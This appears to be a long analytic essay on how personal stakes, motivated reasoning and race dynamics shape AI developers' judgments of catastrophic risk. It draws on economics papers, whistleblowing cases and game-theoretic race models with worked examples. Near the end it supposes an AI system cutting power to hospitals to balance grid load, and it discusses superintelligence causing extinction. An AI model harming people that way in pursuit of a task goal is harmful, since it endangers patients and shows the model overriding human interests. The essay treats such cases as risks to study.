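*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared reported deaths with each province's ceilings from 2005 to 2012, in eight categories that included coal mining, roads and fires. Reported deaths fell by about 45%, but many more provinces finished the year just below their ceiling than just above it. Safety improvements alone would not produce this clustering, because officials cannot control the number of deaths that precisely.

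The pile-up appeared in every category at the end of the year. At the end of the third quarter, Fisman and Wang found a significant break only in coal mining. The year-end break was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to hide or relabel. These patterns suggest that officials adjusted the figures in the last months of the year, once they knew how close they were to the limit.

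Officials had ways to keep the count under the ceiling. A traffic death counted only if the victim died within seven days, so officials had a reason to keep badly injured people alive until the eighth. Some of those patients presumably recovered. Fisman claims only that officials found some way to fudge the numbers, such as recording a death under another cause, not that deaths went unreported. His paper with Wang, however, mentions suspicions that local governments under-reported deaths to the provinces. It also notes that China's official rate of workplace deaths in 2005 was virtually identical to that of the United States, a far richer country.

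Some provinces went further and made the promotion of municipal officials depend on meeting local ceilings, a policy known as "no safety, no promotion". In provinces that introduced it during the study, the chance of exceeding a ceiling fell by about ten percentage points, from 19%. This result is weak because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Fisman and Wang report larger declines in deaths in their abstract, but the effect was not significant when they measured deaths as a share of the ceiling rather than whether a province had exceeded it. They also suggest that the policy may have made it easier for local and provincial officials to collude on the figures.

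Safety could still have really improved. A province could have prevented many deaths and then altered its records to remove the last few. *Where Are the Missing Dead?* (Liu, 2023) used records of more than 13,000 accidents from 2000 to 2005, including years before and after the ceilings were introduced. After their introduction, reported deaths outside road traffic fell by about 42% relative to a comparison group of provinces, while road deaths showed no clear change. Officials may have made factories and mines safer, since they can inspect a mine more easily than they can supervise every driver. But deaths are also easier to conceal in a mine than on a public road, so concealment could have produced the same pattern.

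The ceilings show that career stakes can quickly change officials' behaviour when a superior holds each official to a number. They also show that officials may alter the reported number instead of reducing the danger. Such ceilings are even less useful against a disaster that has never happened. A mining province has deaths to count every year, but the developer of a technology that might someday kill millions would report zero deaths every year until the disaster happened.

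### Leaving an AI company

AI researchers can earn far more than Boisjoly did and usually find another job easily, so dismissal is a weaker threat to them. But much of their pay comes in shares that they keep only after working for a set time, a process called vesting. A researcher who leaves early or speaks out may therefore lose a large sum at once.

OpenAI's exit agreement used to require departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing even their vested shares, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign when he left in 2024. He guessed that the shares he was giving up would have made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. Until then,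 the public could not tell whether former employees kept quiet because they had no concerns or because they feared losing their shares.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter demanding a "right to warn". They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticize the company when the criticism was about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mainly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal.

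A California law that took effect in January 2026 fills part of this gap. It bars large AI developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks, and it protects reports to the authorities or within the company, not to the public. It also doesn't help someone who loses unvested shares by resigning, since her employer has not retaliated against her.

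Jacob Coxon gave up shares in this way when he resigned from Anthropic. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in posts on X that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six for his shares to vest.

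"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Mills. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. He kept his shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, though he can hardly have been trying to help it. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

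Coxon also tried to explain why people who fear a technology go on building it. In his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carried in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but did not expect anyone else to act responsibly, and so concluded that they had to build the technology first. If he is right, an Anthropic researcher may stay because she thinks resigning would make the world more dangerous, and money may have little to do with it.

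### Whether resigning makes a project safer

A cautious person who resigns leaves the project to people who worry less. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous launch. If ten of them resign, and one in five of their replacements would object, only 12 objectors remain. The people who leave also can no longer see what the company is doing, so they can't notice a fault or write the memo that an inquiry will later need. Boisjoly could show the commission what Thiokol had known about the O-rings because he had stayed and kept his records.

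But objectors inside a company are useful only if its managers listen to them. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching, and four executives recommended it anyway. Ten more worried engineers would probably have made no difference. People who stay also keep contributing their skill to a project they think dangerous, and their presence may reassure outsiders that the company is well run. Someone who resigns publicly can at least warn the people a disaster would kill, which nobody did for Challenger's crew.

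The effect of a resignation depends heavily on the person's job. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses some of its ability to find dangers and may keep building at the same speed. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic lost little safety research when he left, and its progress may have slowed very slightly. A company that can hire a replacement within weeks will barely slow down in either case, and most of the effect will come from what the person says when leaving.

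Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that Coxon urged his former colleagues to "call for different conditions", and suggested that rival companies might need to agree on a pace or accept a temporary ban on some improvements. He did not ask his colleagues to resign too. Each employee would give up much less by joining a collective demand than by resigning alone. Managers would also find one harder to ignore, because a company can replace one researcher but not half of them at once. The employees would need to make the demand before a launch, while the company still needs their work.

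## How personal stakes change what people believe about the danger

Employees will demand a delay only if they think a launch is dangerous, and their jobs may influence whether they think so. The self-interest argument takes a developer's belief about the danger as given and predicts how she will act on it. But a developer who fears a disaster can ease her fear either by reducing the danger or by persuading herself that it is small, which is often easier.

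### Workers who decide that their jobs are safe

In 1982, the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled this kind of self-persuasion using cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they doubt a choice they have already made. According to a summary by FEE, a foundation that promotes free markets, they argued that workers take hazardous jobs for the higher wages, later convince themselves that the jobs are safe, and then don't buy the safety equipment on offer.

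*Crime and Punishment Again* (Dickens, 1986) applied the same assumptions to crime four years later. The assumptions are that people can change their beliefs, that they suffer if they are not sure they chose well, and that a belief they adopt now stays with them later. The last assumption causes the trouble, because without it a worker could believe all year that her machine was safe and then drop the belief on the day she had to decide about a guard.

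Suppose a machine injures its operators often enough to cost each of them an average of $500 a year. In a worker's first year, no guard is available, and worrying about the machine is as bad for her as losing $400. In her second year, she can buy a guard for $200 that removes the danger. If she accepts that the machine is dangerous, she bears $400 of worry and pays $200 for the guard, for a total of $600. If she convinces herself that the machine is safe, she avoids the worry but doesn't buy the guard, and she loses an average of $500 in the second year. She runs the first year's risk either way, so denial leaves her $100 better off on average, even though a $200 guard would have prevented the $500 loss.

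A more dangerous machine may or may not make her face the truth. If worry is always four-fifths as bad for her as the danger itself, she is better off facing the truth once the danger exceeds $1,000 a year. If worry is at least as bad for her as the danger, she is better off in denial however dangerous the machine is. Raising the stakes therefore makes her more careful only if her worry grows more slowly than the danger, which is doubtful when the danger is death.

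Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people foresee the consequences of deceiving themselves. This seems odd, and Dickens conceded that dissonance works unconsciously, but he argued that unconscious decisions can still serve a person's interests. He added that the effect in his crime model might be wider if people could not help deceiving themselves.

The crime paper also bases an argument about threats on an experiment with children. Experimenters told the children not to play with a very attractive toy, and threatened some with severe punishment and others with mild punishment. Several weeks later they withdrew the threat, and the children who had faced the severe one were more likely to play with the toy. On the usual interpretation, the mildly threatened children had needed to persuade themselves that the toy was dull, while the severe threat had given the others enough reason to leave it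 alone.

Dickens uses made-up numbers to show that harsher punishment can increase crime. In his example, the share of people who take a criminal opportunity drops to 4% at a moderate punishment, then climbs to about a third as the punishment gets harsher. It doesn't fall below 4% again until the punishment is about twelve times the moderate one. If something similar happens with physical danger, people who take care only because a machine might kill them may never come to believe in taking care for its own sake. Hobbs's view that cockpit experience makes remote pilots safer suggests the opposite.

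### What workers know about their own risks

If most workers in dangerous jobs deceived themselves, their beliefs about danger would correlate only weakly with actual death rates. The evidence is mixed. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cited earlier work by Viscusi finding that workers in more dangerous industries tended to see their jobs as more dangerous. But Singleton, in *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, found almost no correlation between perceived and actual risk of death among American workers without a high school diploma. The correlation was strongest among more educated workers whose jobs exposed them to harmful substances.

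AI researchers are highly educated, but that may not help them judge their risks as well as it helped the workers in Singleton's data, who faced hazards that had already killed enough people to appear in the statistics.

Experience also affects these beliefs, although it is hard to say in which direction. Chikitani (2021), in *Uncertainty over Fatality Risks and the Value of Statistical Life*, used Brazilian employment records to study how workers react when a colleague in the same workplace and occupation dies in an accident at work. The comparison group was workers whose colleague had died of something unrelated to the job, since both groups would be grieving and short-handed. After a work accident, surviving colleagues were 1.29 percentage points (16%) more likely to quit that year. Workers who had been in the job for at least three years showed no such increase.

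Chikitani tentatively suggests that the experienced workers stayed because they already knew how dangerous the job was. That is reasonable, but experienced workers would also stay if they had long ago convinced themselves that they were safe, or if the most frightened among them had left in earlier years. Asking the survivors how many people in their occupation die each year would help test these explanations, because only the first requires them to know.

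*How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) describes several studies in which workers underestimated familiar hazards. Construction workers typically overestimated the danger of tasks they rarely did and underestimated the danger of their routine ones. Railway workers who coupled and uncoupled train cars made similar mistakes. In a survey of 915 people on Norwegian oil platforms, workers mostly associated risk with disasters and major accidents, and less with their everyday tasks.

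On this evidence, outsiders might exaggerate the danger of a catastrophe caused by AI, because it is dramatic and unfamiliar to them. The danger is more familiar to developers, and someone who has helped to train ten models, none of which did anything terrible, may regard the eleventh as routine.

People can also get used to a danger without wanting to deceive themselves. The If Anyone Builds It essay gives the example of anaesthetists. By the 1950s, between one and ten patients in every 10,000 died from anaesthesia, and the rate hardly changed for more than two decades. It fell to less than a hundredth of that level after anaesthetists adopted simple standards for monitoring patients in the 1980s. Researchers had studied the subject extensively before then, but anaesthetists seem to have thought their death rate was good compared with the higher rates in surgery.

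### Predictions that follow a person's interests

People with different beliefs choose different jobs, so experiments are a better test of whether a stake changes a belief. In one experiment, Guy Mayraz assigned participants to be buyers or sellers at some future price, then paid them for predicting it accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high price or a low one. In another experiment, by Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec, people reversed their predictions about a yes-or-no event when their stake in it changed, even though they were also paid for accuracy.

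*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) opens with a review of evidence that includes both experiments and two others on how people react to news about themselves. In those two, participants received several rounds of objective information about how their intelligence ranked against other people's. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect on a participant's intelligence.

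These experiments involved small sums and wounded pride, but medicine offers evidence about people whose lives may be at stake. Bénabou notes that many people refuse tests for HIV or for genes that cause cancer, even when the results are anonymous and everyone has health insurance. These people have about as strong a personal reason as anyone could to learn the truth. A developer who dreads what a safety test might show can likewise avoid running it, so she never has to explain away the result.

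Choosing a project can make a person more hopeful about it. *Priors and Desires*, a theoretical paper, uses the example of someone deciding between a picnic and staying at home. The weather matters to him only if he chooses the picnic, so if he is an optimist, choosing it makes him more confident that it will be sunny. Similarly, an engineer who joins an AI company gains a reason to hope that AI is safe that she would not have had as a bridge designer. The comparison is weaker for extinction, because a bridge designer would die too. She has just as much reason to hope that AI won't cause it, but she has no career or shares that depend on AI being safe.

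### How denial spreads among colleagues

Most developers work in groups, and Bénabou studies when one person's denial makes her colleagues more likely to join in. In his model, group members work on a joint project and all receive the same report about it. Each can accept a bad report or find a way to overlook it, and then either stops or continues. Each cares about the final outcome and about the hope or dread she feels while waiting for it.

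Let *e* be 1 if a member presses on and 0 if she stops, and let *ē* be the average of her colleagues' choices. Her final outcome, apart from the effort of pressing on, is

*θ* × [*α* × *e* + (1 − *α*) × *ē*].

Here *θ* is what the project is worth to each member if everyone continues with it. It is positive if the project is sound and may be negative if it is flawed. *α* is the share of a member's outcome that depends on her own choice, so when *α* is small, her outcome depends mostly on her colleagues' choices.

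Suppose a project is worth 10 to each member if it is sound and −5 if it is flawed. A fifth of each member's payoff depends on her own choice, and continuing takes effort that reduces her payoff by 1. Hoping for an outcome, or dreading it, matters 18% as much as the outcome itself. Everyone initially thinks the project is 90% likely to be sound, and then they receive a report that it is flawed.

| | She accepts the report | She denies it |
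|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues accept it | 0 | −0.20 |
| Her colleagues deny it | −4.72 | −4.47 |

If her colleagues accept the report, they stop, and she has nothing to dread. She does better to accept it too, because denying it would lose her 2 in total, 1 in wasted effort and 1 in damage to herself, while the hope of gaining 10 is worth only 1.8 to her.

If her colleagues deny the report, she loses 4 because of them, whatever she does. If she accepts it, she also dreads that loss, which brings her total loss to 4.72. If she denies it, she loses another 2 through her own effort and damage, but she feels hope instead of dread. Her hope is limited because she knows that people in her group tend to overlook bad reports. It offsets 1.53 of her loss, leaving a total of 4.47. This is less than she would lose by accepting the report, so she denies it too.

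Each member therefore does best by doing what the others do, so the group can end up either facing the facts or ignoring them, although everyone is much better off facing them. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Ordinary herding cannot explain it, because the members have all read the same report and have nothing to learn from each other.

With *q* as the original chance that the project is sound, and *θ*ᴴ and *θ*ᴸ as its value when sound and when flawed, a group can settle into either pattern, for some strengths of hope and dread, if

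(1 − *q*) × (*θ*ᴴ − *θ*ᴸ) < (1 − *α*) × (−*θ*ᴸ).

The right-hand side of the condition is the damage a member suffers when her colleagues press on with a flawed project. In the example it is 4, and the left-hand side is 1.5. If a project is still worth pursuing after bad news, the right-hand side is negative and the condition fails. Her colleagues' optimism then helps her, which makes the bad news easier to accept. This is why a sports team's excessive confidence is fairly harmless.

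Bénabou's model predicts that a shared fate can make people less careful. In the dangerous case, people are more likely to fall into collective denial when their welfare depends more on the group and they have few ways out. He says this denial is especially likely with new and complex technologies that have a small chance of disaster. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares. Most never sold, though they could have at nearly any point.

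A worse disaster can make denial less likely or more likely. If the flaw in the example harmed each member by 10 instead of 5, she would do better to accept the report even if all her colleagues denied it, because her own share of the damage would outweigh the benefit of hope. But Bénabou shows that when members' fates are tied closely enough, worse news can push a previously realistic group into denial. A researcher at a large AI company could be in that position if a disaster would kill everyone and her own work hardly affects its probability. Accepting the danger would then fill her with dread, though she could do little to reduce the risk.

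Denial also spreads more easily from managers to staff than from staff to managers. A manager's decisions affect her staff more than theirs affect her, so when she ignores bad news, they have more to fear and a stronger reason to ignore it too. In Bénabou's model, subordinates therefore adopt their leaders' beliefs. An outsider who finds that an entire company agrees about the danger may be seeing one executive's opinion rather than many independent judgments.

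The best evidence that this happens outside the model comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. The managers were also slower to sell when prices fell. Someone who privately expected a crash would be unlikely to have bought a house, so these managers probably believed what their industry was telling its customers. In another study he cites, bank analysts understood fairly well how mortgage securities would perform if house prices fell, but gave a fall a very low probability even after it had begun.

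These findings show that insiders were sincerely optimistic, but not that their jobs made them so, since people who expected house prices to rise may have been drawn to the mortgage business. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He also relied partly on case studies of disasters, which leave out optimistic groups whose projects went well.

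His model does suggest an explanation of the Challenger launch between calculation and simple error. Pressure from a customer might have led a manager to find the reassuring evidence more convincing than it was. The mistake would have been honest, so he would have had nothing to confess afterwards.

### The most optimistic team goes first

Developers can be too optimistic as a group even if no developer is deceiving themselves. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Several teams could build it, and each independently estimates that chance. Their estimates are right on average but follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Every team wants what is best for everyone and will proceed only if it estimates the chance is below 10%.

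A single team gets an estimate that low about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one team does rises to 58% with five teams and 82% with ten.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any one of several people can take an action alone, the most optimistic of them determines whether it happens. The teams in the example don't compete, and none is greedy or reckless. Those that proceed estimate the risk at about 5% on average, a quarter of its true value. Anyone who interviewed only those teams would find careful people who sincerely thought the technology was fairly safe.

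Wishful thinking makes the problem worse. If the hope of a reward lowered every team's estimate of the danger by five points, the chance that any given team would proceed would rise from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five teams would proceed from 58% to 84%.

Pooling the estimates would help a great deal. The five original teams could agree to act on their average estimate, which would fall below 10% only about 1% of the time. If they agreed to proceed only when at least three of them were in favour, they would proceed about 3% of the time. Both figures assume that the teams make independent mistakes. AI researchers read the same papers and often move between the same companies, so their mistakes are probably related. At the extreme, if all the teams made the same mistake, ten teams would be no more likely to proceed than one, but pooling would not help either.

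The same kind of selection occurs in ordinary jobs. Chikitani points out that when people are unsure how dangerous a job is, those who take it tend to be the ones who think it relatively safe. An economist who assumes that these workers know the true risk will underestimate how much they care about staying alive. He estimates that this mistake lowers the measured value of a statistical life in Brazil from $1.10 million to $0.73 million.

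Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think selection helps explain who runs AI companies. In the If Anyone Builds It essay, they argue that people who really understood the danger of superintelligence didn't start such companies. They write that OpenAI's founders did not include any of the people who were already worried in 2015 that making superintelligence safe would be hard in the way rocket launches are hard. They had talked with eventual founders, so they knew something about what those founders believed. But Yudkowsky and Soares also decide who counts as having understood the danger, and they would not count anyone who understood their arguments and disagreed.

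Selection can also work the other way. A company known for taking the danger seriously, as Coxon thought his colleagues at Anthropic did, may attract people who are more worried than the average researcher.

### Danger stated but not felt

Yudkowsky and Soares think that Thomas Midgley deluded himself about the danger of lead, even though he had suffered lead poisoning himself. But he had a career to protect, so he may have known that lead was dangerous and lied about it. Someone who calls a product safe may be lying, mistaken or deceiving himself, and we can't tell which from his words alone.

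Many heads of AI companies openly admit the danger, so their case needs a different explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that these people have never really pictured it. Their guess depends on distinguishing what people say in public, what they tell themselves in private, and what they actually expect to happen to them. Someone can sincerely warn of a danger without expecting it the way she expects traffic when she crosses a road.

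They infer this partly from what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood". People who believed their work would probably kill their children would be horrified and desperate to prevent it, yet some executives mention the danger and then cheerfully move on to business. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that very large disasters seem to put people into a different way of thinking. Someone who would be distraught to hear that her child had cancer can calmly discuss human extinction, even though her child would die too.

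The essay also suggests why people might speak of a danger they didn't feel. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015, talented executives could raise tens of millions of dollars from worried funders by calling AI a threat to the world. Admitting the danger also made a person sound visionary in certain circles, and joking about it showed that she wasn't frightened. Yudkowsky and Soares offer much of this as a guess.

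People may also get used to a risk estimate that everyone repeats, much as they got used to the death rate in anaesthesia. AI researchers casually discuss chances of catastrophe of 10% or more. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in fifty years, so a 10% risk is ten thousand times their limit. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the engineers base their figure on calculation and the AI researchers mostly on intuition, but do not find this reassuring.

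The missing mood is only weak evidence of rationalization by itself. People with terminal illnesses make jokes, surgeons chat during operations, and it is hard to stay horrified for ten years. Someone who has thought about the danger every day since 2015 might sound calmer than someone who first heard of it last week. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat a later change of reasons as a sign of rationalization. Some AI researchers now say that China will build superintelligence if they don't, a reason people did not give when OpenAI began. But their reasons may have changed because the world did, and many of these researchers joined long after 2015.

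### Evidence that could separate the explanations

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons someone might deliberately release a dangerous AI system: he doesn't understand how great the risk is, he judges that the benefits justify it, or he wants AI to replace humanity. If we leave out the last reason and add those that Coxon and the If Anyone Builds It essay describe, there are four reasons a researcher might keep building. Researchers with different reasons should respond to different things.

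| Why she continues | What should lead her to stop |
|---|---|
| She thinks the danger is small | New evidence that it is large |
| She accepts the danger for the pay or prestige | An equally rewarding job in a safer field |
| She thinks a rival would be more dangerous | Evidence that her company is no safer than its rivals |
| She states the danger but doesn't feel it | Imagining the disaster in detail |

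The last test is complicated by the possibility that a film about human extinction might frighten a researcher into quitting by making the danger seem more probable than it is. Seabury and colleagues write that people overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people avoided flying but went on driving fast, which was more likely to hurt them. The experimenter would need to ask the researcher for her estimate of the danger before and after the film. If it stayed at 20% and she quit anyway, she probably had not felt what 20% meant before the film. If it jumped to 60%, the film might have misled her.

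Private decisions can also show what people expect, as the mortgage managers' houses did. An AI researcher who spends her savings or moves somewhere remote probably takes the danger seriously. Ordinary saving shows very little, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 20% still has good reason to save for a pension. Paying her for accurate predictions could reveal what she expects about smaller failures along the way, but not about extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money.

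Surveys of AI researchers are limited evidence of how personal stakes affect beliefs about the danger. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Grace and others as suggesting that many machine-learning researchers see a greater than 10% chance of catastrophe from superintelligence. Working in the field doesn't stop people from acknowledging the danger, but the figure doesn't show what the same researchers would say if their careers didn't depend on AI. They might say 30%, or they might say 5% because they knew less about it.

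Comparing employees of AI companies with academics in the same field would be more useful, but a gap between the two groups could have several causes. The employees might have joined because they were optimistic, become optimistic after joining, or learned something reassuring that outsiders don't know. To separate the first cause from the other two, a researcher could survey people when they receive a job offer and again two years later, including those who turned the offer down. If optimism only affected who joined, those who accepted would be more optimistic from the start and the gap would not grow, whereas it would widen if the job changed their beliefs. Showing everyone the same good and bad safety results would then help distinguish wishful thinking from inside knowledge, because wishful employees should respond fully to the good results and too little to the bad ones.

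## Rivals and the limits of shared danger

In the first half of the nineteenth century, steamboat crews on American rivers raced each other for passengers, freight and prestige. Higher steam pressure made a boat faster, so some engineers held the safety valve shut. Now and then a boiler burst and killed the crew beside it as well as passengers. Newspapers reported the explosions, so the crews who kept racing could hardly have overlooked the danger.

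Each race may have looked like a reasonable gamble. Suppose a captain has a one-in-5,000 chance of dying in an explosion each time he races, but loses customers that afternoon if he refuses. Over a career of 200 races, his chance of dying this way is about 4%.

Explosions remained common after Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838, but deaths fell after it passed a much stricter one in 1852. Crews had stood next to the boilers all along, so their own danger cannot explain the improvement. The stricter law may explain only part of it, because builders were learning to make better boilers and railways were taking passengers from the rivers. Racing caused only some of the explosions. Others came from poor metal or too little water in the boiler.

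A project started out of fear of a rival can also continue after the rival is gone. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they thought Germany might build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany was nowhere near one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and they tested the bomb two months later. The United States was still fighting Japan, and many of the physicists had spent years on a device they wanted to see work. The best test of a developer's claim that she is building only because of a rival is whether she stops once the rival has stopped.

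### Teams that cut safety to get ahead

Holding back does not protect an AI developer if a rival's system could kill everyone, whereas a steamboat captain who let his rival win was at least safe from the other boat's boiler.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The fewer precautions the winner has taken, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that ruins every team. How much risk a team will take depends on its "enmity", the paper's term for how much worse the team would find a rival's safe success than its own. A team that would be equally happy with either outcome has no reason to take risks.

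Even mild enmity between rivals can lead a team to risk a disaster that would harm it too. Suppose two equally skilled teams take every precaution, so that each has an even chance of winning and there is no danger. One team could make sure of beating the other by accepting a 5% risk of disaster. If it values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.8 and a disaster at 0, then taking every precaution is worth 0.9 on average and accepting the risk is worth 0.95, so it accepts the risk. It would take every precaution only if it valued its rival's success at 0.9 or more.

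The other team can now retake the lead by accepting a risk slightly above 5%. It would face the leader's 5% risk even if it stayed behind, so it gives up very little safety by overtaking. If each small cut in precautions decides who wins, the two teams can keep making cuts until neither takes any precautions.

In practice, skill and luck also affect who wins a race, so a tiny cut in safety would rarely decide it. Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead.

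### A disaster that costs both sides the same

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan (2026) studied a preemption race between two countries building AGI, in which acting first wins most of the prize. Tan concluded that if a disaster would hurt both countries equally, whoever caused it, its size has no effect on whether they launch.

Suppose a successful launch is worth 10 to the country that launches first, the leader, and nothing to the other, the follower. There is a 10% chance that the launch goes wrong and each country loses 1,000. The leader can expect to gain 9 from success and lose 100 from disaster, for a total of −91. The follower can expect to lose 100. Both would much prefer that nobody launched, but each would rather lead than follow, by a margin of 9. If the disaster were ten times worse, the leader would expect −991 and the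 follower −1,000, and the margin would still be 9.

In general, let *V* be the value of a successful launch, *p* the chance of disaster, *D* what a disaster costs each country and *I* the cost of launching. Let *S* be the share of the benefits that goes to the follower. The leader can expect

(1 − *S*) × (1 − *p*) × *V* − *pD* − *I*,

and the follower can expect

*S* × (1 − *p*) × *V* − *pD*.

The term *pD* is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the country compares the two. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I* / [(1 − 2*S*) × (1 − *p*)], which does not depend on *D*. If the country instead compared launching with a world in which nobody launched, launching would be better only if *V* were above (*I* + *pD*) / [(1 − *S*) × (1 − *p*)].

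Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region". In it, countries race to launch even though each expects to be worse off than if neither launched. The table shows how valuable a successful launch must be in each case if launching costs 1, the chance of disaster is 10% and the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of a disaster to each country | Leading beats following | Launching beats no launch, for the leader | Launching beats no launch, for both together |
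|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 1.1 | above 12 | above 23 |
| 1,000 | above 1.1 | above 112 | above 223 |
| 10,000 | above 1.1 | above 1,112 | above 2,223 |

In the basic model, countries launch at the same point in every row, so the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't make them hurry. The suicide region widens because more of their launches are not worth the risk when *D* is larger. The last column is higher than the one before it because a leader that counts its own losses still ignores the other country's.

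Tan contrasts this race with the Cold War, when a country that did not launch its nuclear missiles could expect to survive as long as its enemy held back too. A first strike therefore made sense only if it promised something better than survival, and the worse a nuclear war would be, the less attractive striking first became. Rohin Shah had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because an AI disaster would hurt whoever caused it. In Tan's model that harm deters no one, because a country that waits suffers it too.

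Tan also says the model is consistent with the United States and China speeding up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of extinction. This is weak support, because governments that did not believe the warnings would have done the same.

### Where the cancellation breaks down

The cancellation depends on the risk being exactly the same whoever launches. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if a country goes first and *p*′ the chance if it waits and its rival launches instead. If we leave out the cost of launching and assume that the follower gets nothing, going first beats waiting by

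(1 − *p*) × *V* − (*p* − *p*′) × *D*.

With *V* at 10, *D* at 1,000 and both risks at 10%, the advantage of going first is 9, as before. If the rival's risk is 9% instead, the advantage falls to −1 and the country should wait. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the country should wait even when the rival's risk is only a tenth of a percentage point lower. A large shared loss therefore cancels out of the comparison only when the two risks are almost identical, and otherwise it can easily determine the decision.

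Tan also considers unequal risks, but only for a country that believes it is the safer one. If it puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 11%, its advantage from going first rises from 9 to 19. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium", and it grows with the harm a disaster would do. In this case, fear does speed up the race, because the people most worried about a catastrophe have the most reason to get there before a rival they consider careless. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

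By the same formula, a worried developer has a reason to hold back if she thinks her rival is safer. She may also have one if she thinks they are equally good, because the rival might launch later. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but he compares countries that launch after the same amount of research. Suppose the risk is 10% if she launches now, research cuts it by a tenth each year, and the rival needs another year to be ready. Letting the rival go first would lower the risk to 9%, which is enough to make waiting the better choice.

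The rival might also never launch. Suppose both countries' risks are 10%, and neither side gains or loses anything if both hold back. She should go first only if she is at least 91% sure that the rival would otherwise launch. If the loss from a disaster would be 10,000, she needs to be more than 99% sure. Developers often say that someone else will build a dangerous technology anyway, but the worse they think the danger is, the more certain of this they need to be.

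These sums treat coming second as a missed opportunity. Many governments would see it as a disaster, and Tan assumes that the winner of an AGI race would dominate the loser militarily and economically. If a rival's successful launch counts as a loss of 500 for the developer, she should launch first once she thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to launch. Defeat does not cancel out when she compares launching with waiting, because she suffers it only if she waits. Shah thought extinction would be worse than losing, and in this example it is twice as bad, but a one-in-ten chance of extinction weighs less in the developer's decision than a high chance of defeat.

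### Accidents that might slow a race

Shah was optimistic largely because he expected weaker AI systems to fail in small ways first. Tan argues that such a "warning shot" will do little to slow a race. His examples include an AI system that cuts off power to hospitals to balance the load on the grid. Such an accident might convince both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but they would go on racing because the added harm cancels out when each compares winning with losing. If each believed it was safer than the other, both would race harder.

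However, accidents can also teach people how to prevent a disaster. An engineer who finds out why the system cut off the power can fix the fault in the next one, which makes every later launch safer even if nobody slows down. Shah was relying on this kind of correction. An accident might also make each country less certain that its rival will launch, especially if both publicly suspend their work. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 1,000 and coming second adds no further loss, a fall in that certainty from 95% to 85% would be enough to change the decision.

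In Tan's model, an accident has little effect if it only makes both countries think disaster is more likely. Raising the risk from 10% to 50% would raise the threshold for launching first only from 1.1 to 2. Tan accepts that an accident could matter if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making the leader alone liable for an unsafe launch.

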